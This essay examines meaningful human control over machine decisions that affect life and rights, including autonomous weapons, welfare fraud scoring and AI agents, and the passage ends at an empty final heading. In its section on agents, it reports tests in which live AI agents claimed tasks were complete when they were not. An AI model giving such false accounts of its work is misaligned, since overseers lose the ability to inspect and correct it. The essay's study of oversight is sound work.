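# Meaningful human control over machine decisions that affect life and fundamental rights

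## What meaningful human control is and why people ask for it

People have meaningful human control over a machine when they can understand, direct and stop what it does well enough to answer for the outcome. Those who call for it want people, and not machines alone, to govern decisions that can kill someone or take away a basic right. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it began to spread in 2013. The same demand arises in policing, courts and welfare offices, wherever officials act on a computer's output.

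Machine decisions that affect life and fundamental rights range from military attacks to welfare fraud checks. The Harpy NG is an Israeli loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries its own warhead. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, it can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars, and attack one without further action by the people who launched it. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to check claims for fraud. The software compares a family's declared income with tax and housing records, gives the claim a high fraud score and puts it on a list. A caseworker sees the score and stops the payments.

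The Harpy NG is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A weapon can meet this definition without being sophisticated. The welfare program is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends a target, score or decision which a person then accepts or rejects. Armies also use decision-support systems, and there the distinction between these systems and autonomous weapons is being challenged. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the force.

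People often sort such arrangements by where the human stands in a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop can watch the system and stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody has a part once the system is running. The caseworker is in the loop, and the crew that launched the Harpy NG is out of it. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons to "in the loop" and its "operator-supervised" ones to "on the loop". Under the US definition, though, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, so the operator need not approve each tank. An order can also move the same machine from one category to another. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets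 its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack.

Labels such as "human in the loop" do not describe how well the person does the job. A caseworker who confirms every score without reading it is as much in the loop as a colleague who telephones the family first.

Both decisions touch fundamental rights, the basic legal and moral claims to life, liberty, equal treatment, privacy, a fair hearing and the like. A few rights are absolute, so no emergency or public benefit can make torture or slavery lawful. A state may limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. For example, a court may jail a burglar, and a welfare agency may look at bank records within limits. The right to life doesn't fit fully into either group.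 The law forbids all arbitrary killing but does not count every killing as arbitrary, and in war a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter. These distinctions matter for machine decisions because limiting a right requires a justification that holds in the particular case, and someone has to work out whether there is one. No justification is possible for violating an absolute right, however accurate a machine's score is.

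### How the phrase arose, and its rivals

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons law, compares two British government positions. A defence minister had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based solely on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system could properly assess the principles of the law. These statements need not conflict, because someone always sets some of a mission's parameters. The phrase "human control" alone therefore excluded almost nothing, and "meaningful" was added to narrow it.

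Article 36 asked for at least three things. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why a person or system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack, which may include several targets. It held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and surroundings. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must, at a minimum, be more than a person pressing a button when a computer indicates that they should.

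The 2013 paper acknowledged a hard case in the automatic anti-missile guns that ships already carried. Defenders of these guns argued that they were lawful because the operator understood what the sensor reacted to and controlled where and for how long the gun was on. Article 36 did not reject the argument, but complained that the British government had given no guidance on how tightly the area and time had to be limited.

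The phrase spread partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to its "constructive ambiguity" and to how it let diplomats avoid a dispute over definitions. Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon required a system that could understand "higher level intent", which no existing weapon can do, so under that definition there were no autonomous weapons yet to discuss. The US definition required only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself, so it included Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets and whose autonomy no state had challenged. Discussing what control people must keep was easier than defining autonomy. Campaigners then made control part of their definition of the weapons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), described fully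 autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, banning the weapons was much the same as requiring human control.

The United States already had its own wording. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The department's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the phrase. Judgment is a looser requirement than control, because a commander can exercise judgment in choosing when and where to release a weapon and then have no way to influence it. The "appropriate" level of judgment can also be very low if the setting is simple enough. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the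 vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment.

The directive therefore restricts autonomous weapons mainly through procedure and, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, prohibits no particular weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming missiles do not. The directive also limits how weapons operate. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for new input. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless criticised the revision for missing the chance to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 version, and that criticism is fair with regard to the central phrase.

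The directive may already have been replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

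The parties to the UN weapons convention (formally the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) decide by consensus in Geneva, so their drafts combine wording from competing camps. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 version that would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", a phrase that includes each camp's preferred noun. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary, so a ship's missile defence on the open sea could need less than a drone over a town, but a weapon with no control suited to its setting would be prohibited. Much then depends on who decides what suits the setting. Britain had by then adopted similar wording. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records a government policy that calls weapons without "context-appropriate human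 involvement" unacceptable. "Involvement" is the weakest of the three nouns because it covers even writing the weapon's software.

Campaigners noticed that the word "meaningful" had dropped out of the draft. The draft had gone through further versions by the September 2026 session in Geneva, and the programme that the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, published for that session includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

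### What people want control for

These wordings reflect three aims: to reduce wrongful harms, to have someone answer for the harms that happen, and to respect the person affected. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) identifies the corresponding concerns in objections to autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini turn these concerns into three roles for the human, as a "fail-safe actor", an "accountability attractor" and a "moral agency enactor".

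One argument for human control is that a person can catch a machine's mistake before it causes harm. Testers have fooled image-recognition systems into taking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that no soldier would make. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that even a weapon with a better average record than human fighters could fail disastrously in a case where a human would not. But this argument depends on how well machines perform, which can change. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested early in the debate that machines without fear or anger might come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If that proves true of some task, a person who overrides the machine may add more errors than they remove, and this reason for keeping a person in control becomes weaker.

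Accountability is a separate matter. Criminal law on war crimes requires intent or knowledge. If the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the official who reviewed the weapon could not foresee what it would attack, a court may have nobody to convict for an act that would have been a crime had a soldier done it. This is called a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because it resulted from a machine's choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that state compensation does not fill this gap, because it pays for the damage without condemning the wrong. Formally naming someone as responsible is not enough either, because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, blaming a person who lacked the knowledge or the capacity to act otherwise is unfair and hard to uphold in court.

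Respect for the person affected would matter even if the machine never erred. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that when an autonomous weapon attacks, no one decides whether the target should live or die. Susanne Burri, also a philosopher, replies that a robot following its program shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this comparison reduces taking a life to checking whether the target is legitimate. A family that loses its benefits can make a milder version of Sparrow's complaint if nobody at the agency ever considered their particular case.

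Human control can serve one of these aims and fail another. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and Ramos authorised the troops to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were the platoon leader's own. A person made the decision and accepted responsibility for it, but the harm still happened. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants such machines to inform the decision and never to make it. The opposite could happen if a benefits agency used a program that made fewer mistakes than its caseworkers had, but no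 official could explain or reverse the mistakes that remained. So a claim that a system is "under human control" is incomplete until it is clear which of the aims the control serves.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality means holding back from attacking even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule does not require zero civilian deaths, and it sets no ratio. Article 36 observed that nobody can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive, which is why deciding takes moral judgment. Precautions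 are practical steps that serve the other two duties, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that spare civilians, warning them where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

The Harpy NG shows how the duties interact. An enemy radar is a military object, so attacking it can satisfy distinction. But Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the enemy may move a mobile radar close to a school or a hospital while the weapon is in the air. The weighing the commander did before launch is then out of date, and the duty of precaution calls for suspending the attack if anyone still can.

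These duties apply in armed conflict. Police officers and welfare officials work under human-rights and administrative law, where "proportionality" instead means that a limit on a right must go no further than its aim justifies.

### The order of decisions

When deciding how much of a decision to give to a machine, it is best to start with what control consists of, because nobody can check for control without knowing that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts) and tracing (the outcome can be traced back to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility). The next question is whether some decisions, above all decisions to kill, should stay with people however good machines become. For decisions that may be delegated, people have to set the system's goals and limits before choosing how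 much autonomy it gets within them. A weapon's limits must be set before anyone uses it. Decisions about liberty or benefits need a person involved while the result can still be changed, and that person's role needs as much design and testing as the software. Specific people have to be made responsible before something goes wrong, and past failures in war and public administration are the best check on whether an arrangement that seems sound in theory will work in practice. People also have to settle who is entitled to set the limits, whether commanders, companies, courts, legislatures or states acting by treaty.

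## What control has to consist of

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a truck carrying rockets. The drone recognises the truck by its shape and engine heat. When the drone takes off, the truck is alone on a country road. Ten minutes later, the drone is still on its way, but the truck has stopped at a junction beside a school bus full of children. The commander would now want to call off the attack. Whether the strike is under meaningful human control depends on whether the drone still attacks, and why.

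Much of the later work starts from the account Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. They adapted it from the philosophy of free will, where "control" means the kind of power over an action that makes a person responsible for it.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for acts that have ordinary causes, provided the right kind of process produced them. Some philosophers instead think people are responsible only if they have a special power to choose that is not subject to ordinary cause and effect. On that view, handing a decision to a machine looks like a loss of responsibility, because a machine has no such power.

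The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described that process in 1998 and called it guidance control. It has two conditions. First, the way a person decides must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations, a strong reason to act differently would lead them to do so. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside, know that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. We excuse them because their way of deciding does not respond to that reason.

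The second condition is that the way of deciding must be the person's own. They have to see that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and they need good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person fails this condition because, although their behaviour may respond to reasons, those reasons are somebody else's.

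Fischer and Ravizza mostly considered a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act, much as some philosophers count tools as part of how a person thinks. On this view, the drone, its software, the operator's screen and the commander make up one decision process. For such a process, responding to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no position on whether Fischer and Ravizza are right about responsibility in general.

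### Tracking

Tracking, the condition that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, takes its name from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with an example from tennis. Federer is beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final when a fan watching on television goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that Federer is champion. Play resumes and Federer wins. The fan's belief is true and well grounded, but Nozick would not call it knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

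A weapon's sensors have to pass the same test. They would detect children if any were near the target, and would not if there were none. A clean record of past strikes can't establish this, because the test also covers circumstances that didn't arise in those strikes. In one well-known case, software that seemed good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies was in fact detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. Similarly, a drone could avoid every bus in its trials because all of them were yellow, and then fire on a truck next to a white bus.

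Tracking requires the system to register the facts and to act on them as people's reasons require. The drone's software might label the bus correctly and continue the attack because nobody had programmed it to treat a nearby bus as a reason to stop. The drone could also turn back at the junction because its battery was low. The children would survive, but the drone would have turned back from an empty road too, so it was not tracking the reasons that mattered.

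The tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement of people, machine and place, so the drone itself does not have to recognise children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a self-driving car that cannot cope safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. A commander could similarly confine the attack to a stretch of road closed to civilian traffic, so that the drone breaks off if the truck leaves it. Tracking need not be perfect, so systems that work with probabilities can qualify, but someone has to set how reliable they must be for the purpose at hand. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons on a crowded, changing battlefield.

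### Tracing

The tracing condition deals with outcomes that nobody controls at the moment they occur. A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a machine to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that people may fairly hold them to account for its effects. The condition is not met if two people each understand only one of these things. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it cannot recognise a bus but assume that the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike but, after poor training, trusts the drone to avoid buses. Nobody has bad intentions, and people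 in the organisation have all the necessary knowledge between them, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person understands both things.

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular setting, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will consider all this just because official procedures require it. They also say that users ought to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they should, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard.

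### Why pressing the button does not settle it

In another version of the case, an operator must approve the drone's attack. The screen shows a close-up of the truck with the words "target confirmed", and the bus is outside the picture. The operator has four seconds and presses the button. The operator was in the loop and caused the strike, but would have approved it with or without the bus, so the arrangement did not track the fact that mattered most. Pressing the button is therefore not enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person can have real influence over one part of a process, such as the timing of a shot, but none over a part that matters more morally, such as what the shot will hit.

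On their account it isn't necessary either. Imagine that nobody has to approve the strike, but engineers have built the drone to break off whenever another vehicle stops within fifty metres of its target. Testers have tried the rule with many kinds of bus, by day and by night. The commander knows how often it fails and accepts responsibility for the result. The drone breaks off at the junction. It has responded to the right fact for the right reason, and the commander can answer for what it did.

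The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but argue that following a procedure does not guarantee that the commander understands the weapon. Asaro's rule could still be justified on other grounds, such as respect for the people under attack.

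A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. According to the paper, this meets both conditions for control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. The attack is a deliberate crime, and the commander is clearly responsible. Control of this kind ensures that someone can answer for an act, even when the act is wrong.

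### Whose reasons, and which ones

The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose reasons count. In the school-bus case, the operator may want a quick hit, the commander may want a lawful one, and the states that wrote the law of war want civilians protected. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to ignore its operator at times if it follows the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a designer or legislator. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities rather than one driver's odd reading of them. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so two people could agree on everything the drone does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

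Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale from near to distant. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), distant reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, and near reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. An operator's intention to hit the truck is a near reason, and a policy of protecting civilians is a distant one. A system can follow near reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distant ones. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way correctly but still drive in a way that conflicts with its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The drone that follows the truck to the junction and fires makes the same kind of error.

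However, a reason's distance on the scale does not determine its authority. In the strike, the distant reason should prevail, because no operator's intention cancels the legal duty to protect civilians. In other cases the near reason deserves more weight, for example when headquarters approved a target list last week but the operator can see today that a family has moved into the building. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide in advance which reason prevails in each kind of conflict.

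A second dispute is about whether a system should track the reasons people have or the reasons they ought to have. Philosophers call the considerations a person actually acts on motivating reasons, while normative reasons count for or against an act whether or not anyone acts on them. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Suppose the commander has just lost several soldiers and, in anger, wants the truck destroyed regardless of what is beside it. A drone that fires would be tracking the commander's motivating reasons but not the strongest normative reason against firing.

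Guidance control gives Veluwenkamp some support. An addict lacks it because the addict's behaviour responds very reliably to craving but not to the good reasons for stopping. But his reading seems to reverse the verdict that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has control over it, since the weapon does not respond to the reasons the commander ought to heed. The commander is guilty either way. Veluwenkamp's reading is more useful for someone deciding whether to put a weapon into service, because under the other reading a planned war crime could meet the standard for approval.

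It also creates a difficulty, which Veluwenkamp himself raised. If the danger to the children gives everyone a reason to stop the attack, then a drone that responds to it is not following any particular person's reasons, and tracking cannot help to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many of people's reasons come from their roles. A commander, for example, has a duty to verify a target because of that role. They accept that their reply applies only where someone has a definite role. A simpler solution is to use tracking only to judge the system's behaviour, and tracing to find who is responsible.

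### Other accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) began with weapons rather than philosophy. They feared that without a definition the phrase would become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In Just Security they argued that any definition that excludes many weapons used for decades without controversy must have missed what is new about autonomy. They count a fighter pilot as having meaningful human control even when the pilot has only seconds to fire at an aircraft too far away to see and relies entirely on sensors and computers.

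They drew three elements from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training. These elements are easier to apply than tracking and tracing, and they suit weapons that hit within seconds. They are less helpful with the school bus, because the commander made an informed and lawful decision at take-off, and the first two elements do not clearly require anyone to look again ten minutes later. The third might, if "controllable" includes being able to stop the drone.

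Amoroso and Tamburrini address the delay using the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without the order. A junction with a school bus is not relevantly similar to an empty road, so the commander loses control of the outcome when the truck stops at the junction.

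They also reject a single standard for all weapons and propose "if-then" rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a system only defends against incoming objects in a predictable setting, a person may merely supervise it and keep the power to override it. By default, a person would choose every target, and states would have to agree on each exception. One exception they suggest is for targets that people have selected at the planning stage. An operator would still have to confirm, before the attack, that nothing had changed that could make it unlawful. This check would reveal the school bus, provided that it appeared on the operator's screen.

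*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain", a description of where the system can work and where it ought to. The drone can hit a truck at a busy junction, for example, but its designers should state that it must not. The second property is that people and machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If the designers left checking for civilians to the operator, but the operator assumes that the drone does it, nobody will check.

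The third property is that the people who will have to answer for the system should not be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority they are unable to exercise. An operator who may abort the strike but receives the alert one second before impact cannot use that authority. The fourth is a link between human decisions and the machine's actions that people can follow in both directions. Whoever chooses the fifty-metre limit should realise at the time that lives depend on it, and an investigator should later be able to trace the strike back to that choice. This requires detailed records, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

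Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the person who oversees a system and ask when that person can actually reduce risk. They set four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference. A stop command must reach the drone in time. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation. The operator must know that the bus is there, that the drone will not avoid it, and which command will stop the attack.
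- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it through. Someone whose attention has drifted after hours of uneventful monitoring may not be able to.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to prevent the harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible, and the fourth makes the oversight effective. A commander who knowingly commits a war crime passes the original tests of tracking and tracing but fails the fourth condition, which requires fitting intentions. Designers have limited influence over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a workshop-based study, suggests that motivating work may encourage good intentions but cannot exclude bad ones. The conditions also affect how responsible people feel. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful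 choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

A good overseer does not guarantee a good system. A welfare caseworker might have the time, knowledge, power and will to correct every mistaken fraud flag. But if the software, for no good reason, mostly flags families who have recently moved house, the caseworker will clear them one by one while the system keeps tracking the wrong thing. Tracking is therefore the better test of the whole arrangement, while Sterz and colleagues' conditions are better for assessing an individual reviewer.

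### Whether anyone can check for it

Critics often complain that meaningful human control is too vague a standard to use. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement, but wants states to adopt a refined version. Tracking seems especially open to this criticism because "respond to the relevant reasons" doesn't name any reasons, sensors or acceptable error rates. A manufacturer could therefore claim to meet the requirement, and no inspector could prove otherwise.

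The usual reply is that people must specify these details for each use. For the drone, the relevant reason is to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and the relevant facts include any occupied vehicle within the blast area. Testers can then park a truck alone, beside a bus and beside an empty trailer, vary the light and the weather, and count how often the drone breaks off its attack when it should. They can check tracing by questioning the commander about what the drone cannot do. Calvert describes a similar method for automated vehicles, which divides the system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and then scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

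This answers the objection that nobody can test for tracking. Someone must still make the moral choice of which reasons to test for, and no set of trials will include every situation the drone might meet. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries of a system's use will stay blurred and say that checking them is not a yes-or-no matter. A single score for control could hide the disagreement, so anyone who publishes one should state which reasons and situations it covers.

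### Agents that plan their own steps

The drone in the example has one task and one moment of decision. An AI agent, which divides a general goal into steps and carries them out, may take dozens of small actions an hour. Baum and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight fails for such agents. Having a person approve every action removes the benefit of using an agent, but if someone only reviews the overall pattern later, the harm may already be done.

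One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, most of them requested by students, who tend to ask at short notice. Each refusal has a sensible immediate reason, but together they go against the leader's commitment to supervising students.

Baum and colleagues propose that people write down the distant reasons in advance, in what they call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The person then repeatedly examines what the agent did and revises the agenda. This works only if the agenda leaves room for exceptions, the records are readable, and revisions promptly change the agent's behaviour.

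Today's agents may not be able to meet these demands. The paper cites tests of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting tasks as complete when they weren't. A person who relies on such reports cannot properly inspect the agent's work. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent that can't meet the requirements rather than relax the requirements. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody acts on them.

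Their method suits correspondence better than killing. The research leader can apologise to the students and correct the agenda, but a commander who learns from the first strike that the agenda should have mentioned school buses cannot undo the deaths. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulation, and for a weapon nearly all the learning would have to happen there. Their analysis also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, whereas several people usually share the decisions in a military operation.

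*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms for disaster response, describes how software filters, combines and ranks what operators see. Operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or object. Developers build similar swarms for military use. If an operator were supervising forty armed drones on a map that showed only the targets, a school bus might never appear on it.

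## Whether killing may be left to a machine

The conditions for meaningful human control do not settle which decisions a machine may make. A drone that reliably breaks off its attack on a truck when a school bus is near can be under such control on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, even if nobody approves the strike. Many people who could accept that drone would object to one that targeted the truck's driver, however well it worked.

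This objection differs from worries about error, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose soldiers capturing a town of 100,000 people would wrongly kill twenty civilians, while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill ten, and the same enemy fighters would die either way. Someone who cares only about mistakes should prefer the weapons. Preferring the soldiers requires a reason strong enough to outweigh ten more civilian deaths. Philosophers call such a reason deontological, meaning here that it counts against the weapons even when they give the best results.

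### What autonomous weapons attack now

Armies already let machines choose some targets, mostly without controversy. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, lists missiles, radars and warships as typical targets. Most weapons that choose their own targets operate where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are a crude exception, because they explode under whoever triggers them.

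An incoming missile has nobody aboard, so shooting it down raises none of the objections below. But a warship may carry hundreds of sailors, so a weapon that attacks ships by itself can kill people even though its target profile (the sensor features that make it treat something as a target) describes only a ship. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) suggested that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, and might even limit those aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

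### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews this argument and several like it. They share a structure:

1. Anyone who decides whether to kill a person must recognise that person's worth.
2. A machine cannot recognise it, and treats the person as an object that matches a description.
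3. Therefore, letting a machine decide whom to kill violates the victim's dignity, however accurate the machine is.

Heyns added that the victim cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. The people in whose name the machine kills also give up the chance to make a moral decision.

Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law, arguing that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement. Unlike the explicit rules of chess, the rules of war need interpretation. Under ICRC guidelines, for example, civilians become lawful targets only if their actions cause enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Someone has to decide whether a villager who drives fighters to the front meets all three tests.

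In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer urge campaigners to put dignity ahead of their usual objection that the weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters. Better technology might one day overcome that objection. The objection also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe, although soldiers have dignity too.

Critics object that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague as well, and the law of war depends on both. That is a fair answer, but Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, raises the harder problem that merely asserting that these weapons threaten dignity assumes what the argument has to prove. A person who thinks death is equally bad whoever or whatever causes it will reject the premise that the killer must recognise the victim's worth.

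Rosert and Sauer have two replies to the thought that "when you are dead, you are dead". The first is that a death without a meaningful decision behind it is arbitrary, but this restates the disputed premise. The second is that a society in which no soldier has killing on their conscience may stop caring about it. The second is more persuasive, but it is a prediction about how societies behave and could be false.

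The dignity argument still rules out using the machines in the captured town. Its supporters must accept ten more civilian deaths so that a human makes the decision to kill the enemy fighters. The law accepts a comparable loss of life when it forbids torture even where torture might save lives. However, a ban on torture spares people from being tortured, whereas the fighters in the town die in either case.

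### Shells and mines

Artillery crews often cannot see the people they kill, and a shell cannot recognise their worth. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advises opponents of the weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think that few people now call artillery disrespectful because it is familiar. They borrow Thomas Nagel's remark that a punch in the mouth is an injury and also an insult, because our culture treats it as one. What counts as disrespect therefore depends partly on convention, and they expect people to get used to armed robots much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But familiarity does not make a weapon acceptable. Armies were used to anti-personnel landmines long before most states banned them.

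Opponents of autonomous weapons can also point out that a gunner chooses where to send the shell, while nobody chooses whom an autonomous weapon will hit. Autonomous weapons are harder to distinguish from mines, since nobody chooses a mine's victims either. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent for prohibiting a weapon that its victims trigger, but states adopted it because of the mines' indiscriminate effects, and it does not show that they did so because such weapons are disrespectful.

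### Killing for the right reasons

Another argument concerns motives. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser hold that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, according to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that disputes their view. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Whoever kills in war should do so for the right reasons, for instance because the target is an enemy fighter who threatens others.
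2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot kill in the way that morality requires.

Two of these philosophers later acknowledged a weakness in the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act out of hatred or revenge. If most soldiers kill from bad motives, a concern with motives favours the machine. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

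A defender could answer that an agent without a bad motive may still lack a good one. Many of us would be disturbed by an army that recruited people who felt nothing about killing, even if it trained them to obey every rule. That unease suggests that motives matter, but not that they matter more than lives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser themselves accept that much better performance could outweigh their objection, and halving the number of civilians wrongly killed could well be enough.

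### Respect between soldiers

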